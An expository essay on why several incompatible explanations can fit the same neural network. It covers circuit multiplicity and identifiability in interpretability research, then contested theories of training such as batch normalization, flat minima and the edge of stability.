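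Philosophers of science call this problem *contrastive* underdetermination, where rival theories fit the same evidence. Duhem and Quine wrote about a different kind of underdetermination, which concerns which assumption to blame for a failed prediction. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) gives classical mechanics as an example of the contrastive kind. Physicists can write it in a Lagrangian or a Hamiltonian form, and the two forms posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results.

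### Two ways to compute XOR

XOR is the operation that answers yes when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. One recipe for it is (A or B) and not (A and B). Another is (A and not B) or (B and not A). Two tiny networks can follow one recipe each:

Network P: h₁ = max(0, A + B), h₂ = max(0, A + B − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂

Network Q: g₁ = max(0, A − B), g₂ = max(0, B − A), output = g₁ + g₂

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | Output of P | g₁ | g₂ | Output of Q |
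|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P and Q produce the same outputs, so nobody can tell from inputs and outputs alone which recipe a network uses. Their hidden neurons differ. In P, h₁ is active when A or B is on and h₂ only when both are. In Q, one hidden neuron is active when only A is on, and the other when only B is on.

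Activation patching gives a sharper test because the two recipes predict different results for the same intervention. If we run P on (1, 1) but give h₂ the value it has on (0, 0), the output becomes 2 − 0 = 2, which counts as yes if the threshold is a half. In Q, both neurons output 0 on both inputs, so copying either neuron's activation from one input to the other changes nothing and the answer stays no.

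In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much recording interior units helps to distinguish two noisy networks. In one, the units feed back into one another. The other is a chain without feedback whose outputs follow exactly the same probabilities at a chosen delay. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish them, however many trials are run. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units reaches the same odds after about four trials.

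Reading a neuron still involves choosing a threshold. In P, h₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it reads as "A or B" if the threshold is between 0 and 1, and as "A and B" if it is between 1 and 2. The second reading fails because both hidden neurons would then mean "A and B", and neither could distinguish (0, 0) from (0, 1), which need different outputs. In a network with spare neurons, more readings fit.

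### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and his co-authors counted how many explanations fit the same small network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, so that it would be small enough to check every circuit, and followed the field's two usual strategies. The circuit-first strategy finds a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and works out what its neurons compute. The algorithm-first strategy starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that behave like its steps when researchers swap their activations.

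The circuit-first strategy found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be read as a sequence of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The algorithm-first strategy, tried with two candidate algorithms, found perfect matches for both, in 159 versions that differed in which neurons corresponded to which step. When the experiment was repeated on various logic gates, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. Training a network on up to four gates at once lowered these numbers, probably because it had less spare capacity. None of the networks had only one circuit-first explanation.

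The largest counts of explanations make the disagreement look greater than it is. In one reading that Méloux and colleagues print in full, one neuron means "the inputs are not both on" and another means "neither input is on". A neuron in the next layer can be labeled as combining the two with "or" or as copying the first. Both labels give the same answer on every possible input, because whenever neither input is on, "not both" is also true. They would differ only if someone forced the neurons into a combination that never occurs, and the circuit-first strategy includes no such intervention.

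Swapping activations narrowed the possible explanations much further. In another network of the same size, only 4 of 56 possible recipes for XOR matched. All four combined "A and B" with "A or B" or their negations, and none used "A and not B". The experiment therefore showed roughly which recipe the network used, but not which neurons carried it out, because either of two neurons could stand for "A or B".

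### Too little evidence, or too many routes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al.), which also set out the null test against random networks, distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit the same network. In *underspecification*, the evidence is insufficient to distinguish between different descriptions, as with the inputs and outputs of P and Q. In *overdetermination*, the network has several routes to its answer, each sufficient on its own.

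In one example of overdetermination, a network has one input, X, and two internal units, A and B, that both copy it. The output is A or B. A circuit with only A, one with only B, and one with both all reproduce the network's output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because the circuits with only A and only B are the same size and the two units play the same role. But if researchers set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the explanation "only B matters" predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead refutes "only A matters", which leaves the explanation that contains both.

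They turn this into a definition. A researcher first chooses a set of questions about the network, such as "what would it output if A were 1?", a set of allowed explanations, and a measure of error. Each explanation e then has an average error

L(e) = average over the questions q of the gap between the network's answer and e's answer

The explanation is identifiable if exactly one allowed candidate has the lowest L, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. If some candidate answers every question perfectly, adding questions can rule out rivals but cannot create new ones. Overdetermination therefore calls for more varied interventions, while underspecification calls for a narrower class of explanations. In a large network, it is hard to find interventions that separate the routes because nobody knows the routes beforehand.

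### Many circuits in one language model

Researchers have also found different circuits for the same task in trained language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for subnetworks that can do the indirect-object task (choosing "Mary" over "John") with everything else set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Two of their subnetworks, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, chose the right name every time and shared 96 connections. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

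Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally performs the task through several mechanisms at once, but their own results leave room for doubt. When they removed the first subnetwork, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, although the remaining model still contained 93 per cent of the second subnetwork. Either the shared connections are essential to both subnetworks, or the second works only when the parts around it are inactive. In either case, the two are not independent mechanisms running side by side.

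Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked small language models questions that need an intermediate step, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with those from a question about the hero often changed the answer to "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone, judging by the model's scores for the two answers.

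This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model favored the right answer only slightly, but in 4 of 13 where it favored that answer more strongly. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results and calls the pattern exploratory. It suggests an ordinary explanation for some of the rivals. When a model only slightly favors an answer, many small effects can add up to change it, whether or not the neurons involved form a mechanism.

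### When reasonable analysts disagree

Chen's team deliberately searched for rival circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often they arise unintentionally, just because two competent people made different choices. An auditor would want to know this, and Mahale did the work with the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires in mind.

Mahale pre-registered the analysis plan and the criteria for success before the main run. The plan covered seven choices an analyst makes when looking for a circuit, including the search method, what to substitute for switched-off activations, and how to score the result. Every option came from a published implementation. Combining the options gave 15,840 analyses of the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, excluding one search method that crashed on every run. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold for success. The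 other 7,561 each yielded a circuit that did, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about its size and the layers it mainly occupied.

The flip rate is the probability that two analyses picked at random give different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of analyses, n is the number that produced a particular claim, and the sum runs over all the claims. Suppose ten analyses produce three claims, split 5, 3 and 2. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of analyses, 5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1 = 28 agree, so the flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or about 0.69.

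Mahale's flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The most common claim, made in 41.1 per cent of the analyses, was that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common, made in 28.5 per cent, was that it depends on a few components, mainly in late layers. The choice of scoring measure had the most influence, but requiring everyone to use the same one would lower the flip rate only to 59.4 per cent.

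However, much of the conflict between early-layer and late-layer claims comes from circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. All 2,067 circuits of the largest size led to the same claim, which must be the early-layer one, given its frequency. So about two thirds of the early-layer, many-component claims came from circuits with nearly a third of the network's connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the claim, the flip rate fell to 27.1 per cent. This is the fairer figure for how often two analysts would disagree about where the behaviour is, and it is still too high for an audit.

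The discovered circuits were also more stable than random circuits of the same size. For claims that included size, their flip rate was 27.5 per cent, against 42.3 per cent for the random circuits. When size was not matched, the random circuits looked more stable, but only because a large random circuit touches every component and so always yields the same claim. Circuit discovery therefore picks up information about the model. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model.

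### Different circuits, same mechanism

Two analysts who report different circuits might still be describing the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this is common. In their copying task, a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C, and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the words were and obtained 75 circuits from five language models.

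The circuits differed a good deal. In the largest model, two circuits found separately with words of the same frequency shared, on average, only 39 per cent of the connections that appeared in either one. In the four bigger models, circuits for rare words were also larger than circuits for common ones, which could mean that these models process rare words differently.

To test this, Makou and colleagues added the connections that appeared for only one frequency to the core shared by all the circuits. If connections found only for rare words were specialised for them, they should have helped mainly with rare words. But the added connections helped with other frequencies 81 to 97 per cent as much as with their own. Connections found for most frequencies alone recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. The researchers call this *degeneracy*, a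 term from biology for structurally different parts that do the same job.

They also trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules that relied on different components. This was to check that their procedure could detect a real difference, and it did. They did not look for specialisation at particular word positions or inside a component.

Mahale anticipated the objection and checked whether the GPT-2 circuits got the same examples right. Two circuits agreed on about 60 per cent of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015, so the circuits were not interchangeable. Circuits with ten connections got about 51 per cent of examples right, and a circuit that cannot do the task does not explain how the model does it. But kappa also stayed below 0.05 for larger, more accurate circuits.

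The two studies are compatible. Makou's team mainly used one search method with one setting per model, and all the circuits from the four larger models retained at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied the method and included much weaker circuits. A difference in structure is poor evidence of a difference in mechanism, so researchers need to test whether one circuit can replace the other.

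Some claims hold up whichever circuit a researcher finds. "These two attention heads are the circuit" has many rivals, but "some set of at most two heads is enough" is true if any pair works. He and colleagues prove that what such a claim costs to establish depends on D\*, the average information per experiment that separates the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. If D\* is zero, no number of experiments will do. Otherwise, establishing the claim with an error rate of α takes on average at least

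log(1/α) / D\*

experiments. With α = 0.05 and D\* = 0.01, that is about 300. In seven language models, they established 220 of 223 such claims about circuits and about a refusal mechanism, usually at about the cost they had predicted.

### Choosing among explanations that fit

Researchers have to restrict the explanations they will consider, because otherwise almost anything fits. To say that a network implements an algorithm, a researcher needs a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild conditions any algorithm matches any network perfectly. For instance, if a layer still distinguishes all four combinations of A and B, a flexible mapping can extract "A or B", "A and not B" or any other function of the two. The mapping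 then computes the function that the researcher credits to the network. The team got nearly perfect matches even with untrained networks, and the mappings worked on new data, so testing on held-out data would not have exposed the problem.

Many researchers therefore allow only linear mappings, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that this rule is contested. Small recurrent networks that repeat sequences have used clearly nonlinear representations, though nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model in which a step of an algorithm depended on one.

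Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a broader guide, a set of *explanatory virtues* drawn from the philosophy of science. They define a virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. The main ones are:

- **Accuracy**: the observed data are probable if the explanation is true.
- **Precision**: the explanation concentrates its predictions on few outcomes, as Popper wanted.
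- **Simplicity**: it posits few entities, has a short description, or needs only a short program to generate it.
- **Unification**, which Kuhn called scope: it ties together observations that would otherwise seem unrelated.
- **Fruitfulness**: it predicts data that nobody had when they thought of it.
- **Being hard to vary**: any small change to it loses more in accuracy than it saves in complexity.
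- **Lawfulness**: it appeals to general principles about neural networks.

They also require consistency and falsifiability, and they give most of the virtues a formula. For example, they measure how well an explanation E accounts for several observations together by

log [ P(all the observations | E) / product of P(each observation | E) ]

Suppose a model fails at each of two tasks half the time. An explanation in which the tasks use separate circuits predicts that the model will fail at both in a quarter of cases. An explanation in which they share a component predicts that the failures will always occur together, so the model will fail at both in half the cases. If the failures do occur together, the shared-component explanation scores log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit and the separate-circuits explanation scores 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that most work on circuits does poorly by this standard,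 since researchers usually study one circuit at a time.

In one case a more complete explanation replaced two rivals. Researchers had trained networks on group composition, for instance working out which single shuffle of a small pack of cards equals two shuffles in a row. Two teams then gave inconsistent explanations of the same model. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) showed that both had left much of the internal structure unexplained, and offered an account that includes it. The paper tested this account with *compact proofs*, which use an explanation of a network to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Running the network on every input also proves this, but a good explanation allows a much shorter proof with nearly as strong a guarantee. The new account gave such guarantees for many of the networks. Many of the others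 turned out not to fit the account, so the test helped separate networks that fit it from those that did not. Nobody yet knows how to make compact proofs work for much larger models.

One objection is that these virtues may reflect human taste. People like short, unified stories, but training does not reward a network for being easy to describe. The three kinds of simplicity can also rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging SAEs by the length of the whole description, instead of by the number of active items, removed unwanted feature splitting and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size. They may have found the better measure, but a researcher using the other would have reached different conclusions about which features a network has.

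Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge the danger by separating virtues from *values*, the properties that researchers happen to prize. They mostly refer to other philosophers for evidence that their virtues do track truth. The objection is weakest against fruitfulness, because new data can show whether an explanation has it, and strongest against simplicity. A simple explanation has fewer adjustable parts that could be fitted to chance patterns, which is a good reason to prefer it to an elaborate one. But as Méloux's team points out, this is no reason to reject a circuit for having one more neuron than its rival, and in the network with two identical routes there is no sensible basis for preferring either.

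### Whether there is one true explanation

Realists think that a network implements a particular algorithm and that a good explanation describes that algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept only explanations that refer to real parts of the network. They adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's *no miracles argument*, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They extend it first to machine-learning models and then to explanations of those models.

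Predictive success is weaker evidence that an explanation is true when a rival explanation also predicts the network's behavior. If two incompatible accounts both predict what a network does, at least one of them is false despite its success. Success is stronger evidence for an explanation that has passed tests its rivals failed.

Pragmatists judge an explanation by what it lets people do, so several explanations may serve equally well for someone who only wants to predict or steer a model. Williams and colleagues add that researchers should not expect a single correct way to divide a network into parts, since mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms and no level is more real than the others. On this view, a small SAE can find a "dog" feature where a larger one finds features for individual breeds, without either being wrong. But explanations that contradict each other, such as "only A matters"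 and "only B matters," cannot both be right.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatist view of which questions to ask, but holds that once researchers have fixed the questions, the allowed explanations and the measure of error, which explanation fits best is a fact about the network. It adds that realists need identifiability too, because evidence that fits several algorithms cannot show which one is true. It recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits the evidence, instead of whichever one their method happened to find.

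Realists can also accept that set of explanations when it describes the network. If either of two routes can produce a behaviour on its own, "either route is enough" is a single true statement about the mechanism. Pragmatists can use it too, because removing a dangerous behaviour requires switching off both routes.

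## Explanations of how networks learn: intuitive stories and quantitative predictions

Interpretability claims are about trained networks. Other researchers ask why training works at all, and why a network trained on one set of examples also does well on new ones. Many of the answers have been plausible stories, and in December 2017 two researchers publicly criticized the field for this.

### The alchemy dispute

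Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won an award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the main machine learning conference, for an influential older paper. In the acceptance talk, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017).

Yann LeCun of Facebook, a pioneer of deep learning, found Ali Rahimi's complaint insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineering has nearly always come before theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought the complaint was dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would succeed, although it did in practice. They turned to methods that came with proofs, which LeCun compared to looking for lost car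 keys under a street light because the light is better there.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemy is useful and said he deeply respected people who quickly build intuitions and make systems that work. He complained that they could not pass those intuitions on, so the work looked like magic to newcomers. He asked for "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would let others catch up.

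Rahimi and Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, added that the rigour they wanted was mostly better experiments, of the kind a physicist runs to explain a puzzling system. They wanted researchers to ask whether an explanation identifies the underlying cause or only provides an intuition. They also corrected one of the three examples of alarmingly unstable training from their talk. A colleague had traced it to an ordinary software bug, in which a change in rounding turned a setting of 0.999 into exactly 1 and made the program divide by zero.

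LeCun is right that steam engines came before thermodynamics, but that doesn't answer the request, because somebody still had to work out the thermodynamics. In a later talk, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues made the request more concrete by proposing that researchers remove the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works. The argument was still going in 2024, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a keynote called *Is this really science? A lukewarm defense of alchemy*.

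### Batch normalization and the shifting inputs

Rahimi and Recht had used batch normalization as an example of a method that works "amazingly well in practice" and that nobody understands. Developers usually train networks on small batches of examples. Batch normalization adds a step inside the network that takes each neuron's values across a batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the values are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 2.24, so they become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The step then multiplies them by a learned number, γ, and adds another, β, so that the network can undo the normalization if training favours that.

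Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced batch normalization and reported that it let a leading image classifier reach the same accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps. They argued that the method should help because each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, which change as those layers learn, so the later layer has to keep readjusting. They called this change *internal covariate shift*. Statisticians already used "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs to a whole learning system, which was known to cause problems.

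Their example of the harm was a network that uses the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), whose slope is 0.25 at x = 0 but only about 0.00005 at x = 10. If changes in the earlier layers push x to 10, almost no gradient gets through and learning nearly stops. On this account, batch normalization keeps x near 0.

The covariate shift explanation of batch normalization is easy to picture, and most of the field accepted it for about three years. Early on, Gal (2015) wrote in *The Science of Deep Learning* that researchers had found batch normalization fails in certain network structures, "but we have no hypothesis to alter or reject". Nobody had derived from covariate shift where the method ought to fail.

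In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested a prediction of the theory that batch normalization works by keeping each layer's inputs stable. If the theory is right, making the inputs unstable again should remove the benefit. They trained an image classifier without batch normalization, with it, and with it plus random noise added immediately afterwards. The noise had a different mean and spread at every training step, which made each layer's inputs less stable than in the unnormalized network. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalized one, and much better than the unnormalized one.

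A defender of the original story could object that random noise is the wrong kind of shift, since what matters is the disturbance that earlier layers cause by learning. The team tested this in a second experiment. They computed the gradient for one layer's weights, updated all the earlier layers, and computed the gradient again. The more the earlier layers' learning disrupts this layer, the more the two gradients should differ. On the original story, batch normalization should have made them more similar, but they often differed more with it. In a 25-layer network without activation functions, the gradient hardly changed in the ordinary version, while in the normalized version the two gradients were almost uncorrelated. The normalized version still trained much better.

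One of their results also shows that instability can be harmful, because the same noise stopped the ordinary network from training at all. Batch normalization may therefore help a network tolerate shifting inputs, but Ioffe and Szegedy made a different claim.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed another explanation, that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. A gradient gives the best direction only for a tiny step, but if it changes little along the way, a long step in that direction can still lower the loss. When they moved along the gradient and measured how much it changed, the change was smaller in networks with batch normalization by a factor close to 100, especially early in training. They also proved that if one normalization step is added to a network while its weights, γ and β stay fixed, the gradient with respect to that layer's outputs is at most γ/σ times its former size,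 where σ is the standard deviation that the step divides by. They report that σ tends to be large in practice.

The smoothness explanation is better because it comes with measurements, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence against covariate shift. The measurements show that smoothness and fast training occur together. Other normalization methods the team tried also gave smoother losses and similar speed, even though they shifted the inputs more than an ordinary network does, which is further evidence against covariate shift. To show that smoothness causes the speed, someone would have to deliberately make the loss rough in a normalized network and see whether training slows, much as the team deliberately disrupted stability. In April 2026 a group of theorists still listed normalization layers among the things they hoped simple, solvable models would explain.

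### Flat valleys

Santurkar and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting a possible reason why networks with batch normalization also generalize better, meaning that they do better on examples outside the training set. They wrote that a smoother loss might lead training to flatter minima, which "are believed to facilitate better generalization". They offered this as a possibility for future work, and the belief they cited was a second intuitive story.

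The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each position is one setting of the weights. Training moves downhill and stops in a valley. New examples change the landscape slightly, which shifts the bottom of the valley. In a wide, flat valley, the shift hardly changes the height at the point where training stopped, but in a narrow ravine it leaves that point partway up the wall. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that flat minima generalize better. Nitish Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2016, when they found that training on large batches tended to end in sharper minima and to generalize worse.

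Researchers usually measure how narrow a valley is by its *sharpness*, the curvature of the loss in the most curved direction. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature a, the loss rises by about ½aδ² when the weights are a distance δ from the minimum. With δ = 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.01 if the curvature is 2 and 0.5 if it is 100.

In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed what is wrong with this measure. A network with two weights is enough to see it. Let

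output = w₂ × max(0, w₁x)

and suppose that the only training example says that x = 1 should give 1. For positive w₁, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero whenever w₁w₂ = 1. At any such point the sharpness works out as w₁² + w₂².

| w₁ | w₂ | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = 3 | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 100.01 |

The two networks give the same output for every x, so they generalize equally well on any data, yet one sits in a valley fifty times as sharp. The same is possible in networks with many layers of such units, because multiplying the weights into a unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the output unchanged. The mistake in the landscape picture is the assumption that new data would move both valleys by the same distance. The bottom of the sharp valley would move correspondingly less.

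This rules out the claim that a network must lie in a valley that is flat by this measure to generalize. Flatness and generalization could still be connected among the networks that training produces, since training does not rescale weights arbitrarily. The result also does not affect measures that account for the size of the weights. If sharpness is defined as the effect of changing each weight by a given *percentage*, both networks in the table score 2.

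In 2019, Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, varying choices such as network width and depth, batch size and learning rate, and checked which of more than 40 proposed measures predicted generalization. A simple correlation can mislead because, if small batches happen to improve generalization, anything that changes with batch size will seem to predict it. So they also compared networks that differed in only one choice at a time and checked whether each measure still ranked them correctly. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some ranked the networks in the wrong order. Measures related to sharpness were among the best.

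Flatness therefore passed a test that many rival measures failed, although the intuition that made people believe in it is flawed. Ranking networks correctly also falls well short of explaining them. Common training methods steer towards regions of lower curvature, but researchers do not know why this improves generalization only in some cases.

### The edge of stability

Curvature does matter a great deal to training itself, and here researchers have a prediction with a number in it. Consider a loss with one weight, ½ax², whose curvature is a and whose lowest point is at x = 0. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, ax, multiplied by the step size η (also called the learning rate), so each step gives

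new x = x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

The distance from the bottom shrinks if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which means that a positive curvature a must be below 2/η. With η = 0.02, the limit is 100. At a curvature of 90, each step multiplies x by −0.8, so x jumps from one side of the valley to the other but gets closer to the bottom. At 110, each step multiplies x by −1.2, and after 20 steps it is 38 times as far from the bottom as when it started. With many weights, the same thing happens separately in each direction, so too much curvature in one direction is enough to make the whole process diverge.

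The textbook advice is to keep the step size η small enough that the sharpness, the maximum curvature of the loss, stays below 2/η, so that the loss falls at every step. However, in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the sharpness of neural networks kept rising until it reached 2/η. It then stayed at or just above that value for the rest of training, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell in the long run. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from all the training examples.

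When Cohen's team kept training a small network after its sharpness passed the limit, it seemed at first to be diverging. The weights swung back and forth in the sharpest direction, further each time, until the loss shot up after about 215 steps. The loss then came down again and training continued. Someone who knew the theory would have expected training to diverge, get stuck, or jump to a flatter region and stay there.

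Staying under the limit would have made training impractically slow. In one standard image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 during training with extremely small steps. Keeping 2/η above the final value would require a step size under 0.0009.

The claim is unusually easy to test, because the formula says where the sharpness should stop before anyone trains the network. Cohen and colleagues tested it in several ways:

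- They trained the same networks with a range of step sizes. The level at which the sharpness stopped changed with the step size, as the formula requires.
- They trained a network with a step size of 2/200 until its sharpness levelled off at about 200, and then cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness started to rise at once and stopped again at about 300. A network that had simply run out of sharper places to go would have stayed where it was.
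- They added momentum, which makes each step carry over part of the previous one. The theory then gives other limits: (2 + 2β)/η for one common version and (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) for another, where β now stands for the amount carried over. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, these come to 380 and about 136, on either side of the ordinary limit of 200. In every case they ran, the sharpness rose to the predicted limit and levelled off.

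These are severe tests in Mayo's sense, because if the sharpness had levelled off for a reason unrelated to stability, it would very probably not have matched the different value predicted for each algorithm.

The law has limits, most of which Cohen and colleagues state themselves. It describes full-batch training, which hardly anyone uses. With small batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a particular value, though the step size and batch size still strongly influence it. With one common loss function, the sharpness falls again at the end of training. The effect is weaker in very wide networks and on easy tasks. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that sharpness is related to generalization, and they say they do not know why sharpness rises in the first place.

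The two-weight network shows that curvature can affect training without affecting the finished function. With a step size of 0.02, gradient descent cannot settle at w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, where the sharpness is 100.01, because the limit is 100. It could settle at w₁ = w₂ = 1, which gives the same function. The step size therefore influences which weights training ends up with. This also complicates the smoothness account of batch normalization. If training pushes the sharpness of many kinds of network up to 2/η, how smooth a loss looks during training depends partly on the researcher's choice of step size.

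Later work explains fairly well why training does not blow up. Suppose the loss is ½sx² and training can change the curvature s. The gradient with respect to s is ½x², so whenever x swings widely, gradient descent pushes s down, and once the curvature is under the limit the swings die away. Alex Damian and colleagues worked out a general version of this in 2022. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function that behaves the same way and proves why its sharpness ends up close to 2/η. Such a function is hard to construct, since many other simple models also recover from too much curvature but finish well below the limit. Theorists are still working out the details, for example in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

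### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and 12 colleagues (2026) think that results like this one are the beginnings of a real theory. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they call it *learning mechanics*, because it would describe how a network moves through the space of possible weights much as mechanics in physics describes how objects move under forces. They want it to make refutable, quantitative predictions about averages and totals, such as the loss or the sharpness, rather than about individual weights.

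Simon and colleagues are optimistic mainly because researchers know the exact rule that changes a network's weights and can record every number during training. They think complexity, rather than missing information, has held the theory back. The edge of stability is one of their chief examples. Jeremy Cohen, who studies it, is one of the paper's authors, so they are not neutral judges of its importance, but later work has strengthened their case. In 2025 Cohen and others showed that, for several full-batch training methods on realistic networks, a smooth path with a penalty on curvature closely matches the whole course of training. The step size determines the strength of the penalty.

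The best learning rate usually changes as networks get wider, so developers of a large model cannot simply copy it from a small one. A theory of infinitely wide networks gives rules for rescaling the starting weights and learning rates so that the best setting stays nearly the same. Developers can then find that setting on a small model, with less computation, and use it on a large one. This is the kind of success that Lakatos looked for, because the theory made a prediction about networks that nobody had yet trained. The success is partial because the theory describes the limit of infinite width and does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

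Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as developers increase data, computing power or model size. The loss follows a power law, so each tenfold increase reduces it by the same proportion. Developers rely on these curves, but they have to measure the proportion for each kind of model. Simon and colleagues say that calculating the proportion beforehand would be a decisive test of any explanation, and that nobody can yet do this reliably in realistic settings.

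The paper also states what would refute one of its own working assumptions, which it calls the Discretization Hypothesis. Many theorists suspect that a real network is a rough approximation to an infinitely large one, much as a grid of points approximates a smooth surface, so that finite size saves money but generally makes performance worse. The hypothesis would be false if somebody found a general benefit of finite size that cannot be had in any other way. People could disagree somewhat about what counts as "general", but few of the stories told about training come with a stated condition that would refute them.

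Simon and colleagues list seven things they want from the theory, including that it be intuitive, meaning "simple, illuminating, and satisfying". Solvable toy models are meant partly to give people an intuition for what to look for in real networks. They advise newcomers to find the intuition underneath a result and then check it with simple experiments, which is close to what Rahimi had asked for. They also agree with him about the current state of the field, writing that training and using large models "remains more alchemy than science".

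They encourage theorists to search experiments for simple regularities, and observe that most quantities do not follow a simple law, or do not seem to until someone plots them against the right variable. A law found by trying different plots needs to be tested on new networks, just as a label based on the photographs that activate a neuron most needs to be tested on new images. The edge of stability avoids this problem because its threshold came from a calculation about quadratic functions.

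Simon and colleagues describe interpretability as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. They compare it to biology, and learning mechanics to physics. They think a theory of training could help by showing when interpretability's usual assumptions hold, including those that sparse autoencoders depend on.

### Which explanations are worth having

An explanation can be precise and testable even if the phenomenon it explains hardly matters. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) make this criticism of work on three popular puzzles in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. In 2024, 389 papers at three leading conferences mentioned at least one of these puzzles.

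*Double descent* is the finding that as a network grows, its error on new examples can fall, rise and then fall again. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that the effect generally disappears with ordinary precautions against overfitting, and that studies of how large language models scale do not usually show it. *Grokking* occurs when a network fits its training examples perfectly but only much later becomes good at new ones. It shows up mainly in small artificial tasks, or when researchers start the network with unusually large weights. According to the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, a large untrained network contains a small one that would do just as well if trained by itself. This seems to be true, but the known ways to find the small network involve training the large one first.

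They also invented a theory to show how little it means to fit a known result. They took published examples of double descent and grokking, rounded the weights, counted how many were prime, and found that in both cases the count tracked the networks' performance on new examples. One could make up a reason for this, such as hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data, but nobody would believe the theory, because it fits only the cases it was made for.

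Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that researchers should use such puzzles to test broad theories and judge explanations partly by what people can do with them. They accept that usefulness is hard to foresee, but argue that a noisy estimate is better than none. They also advise researchers to state their predictions in advance and to test an explanation outside the setting where it arose, which would help with any explanation.

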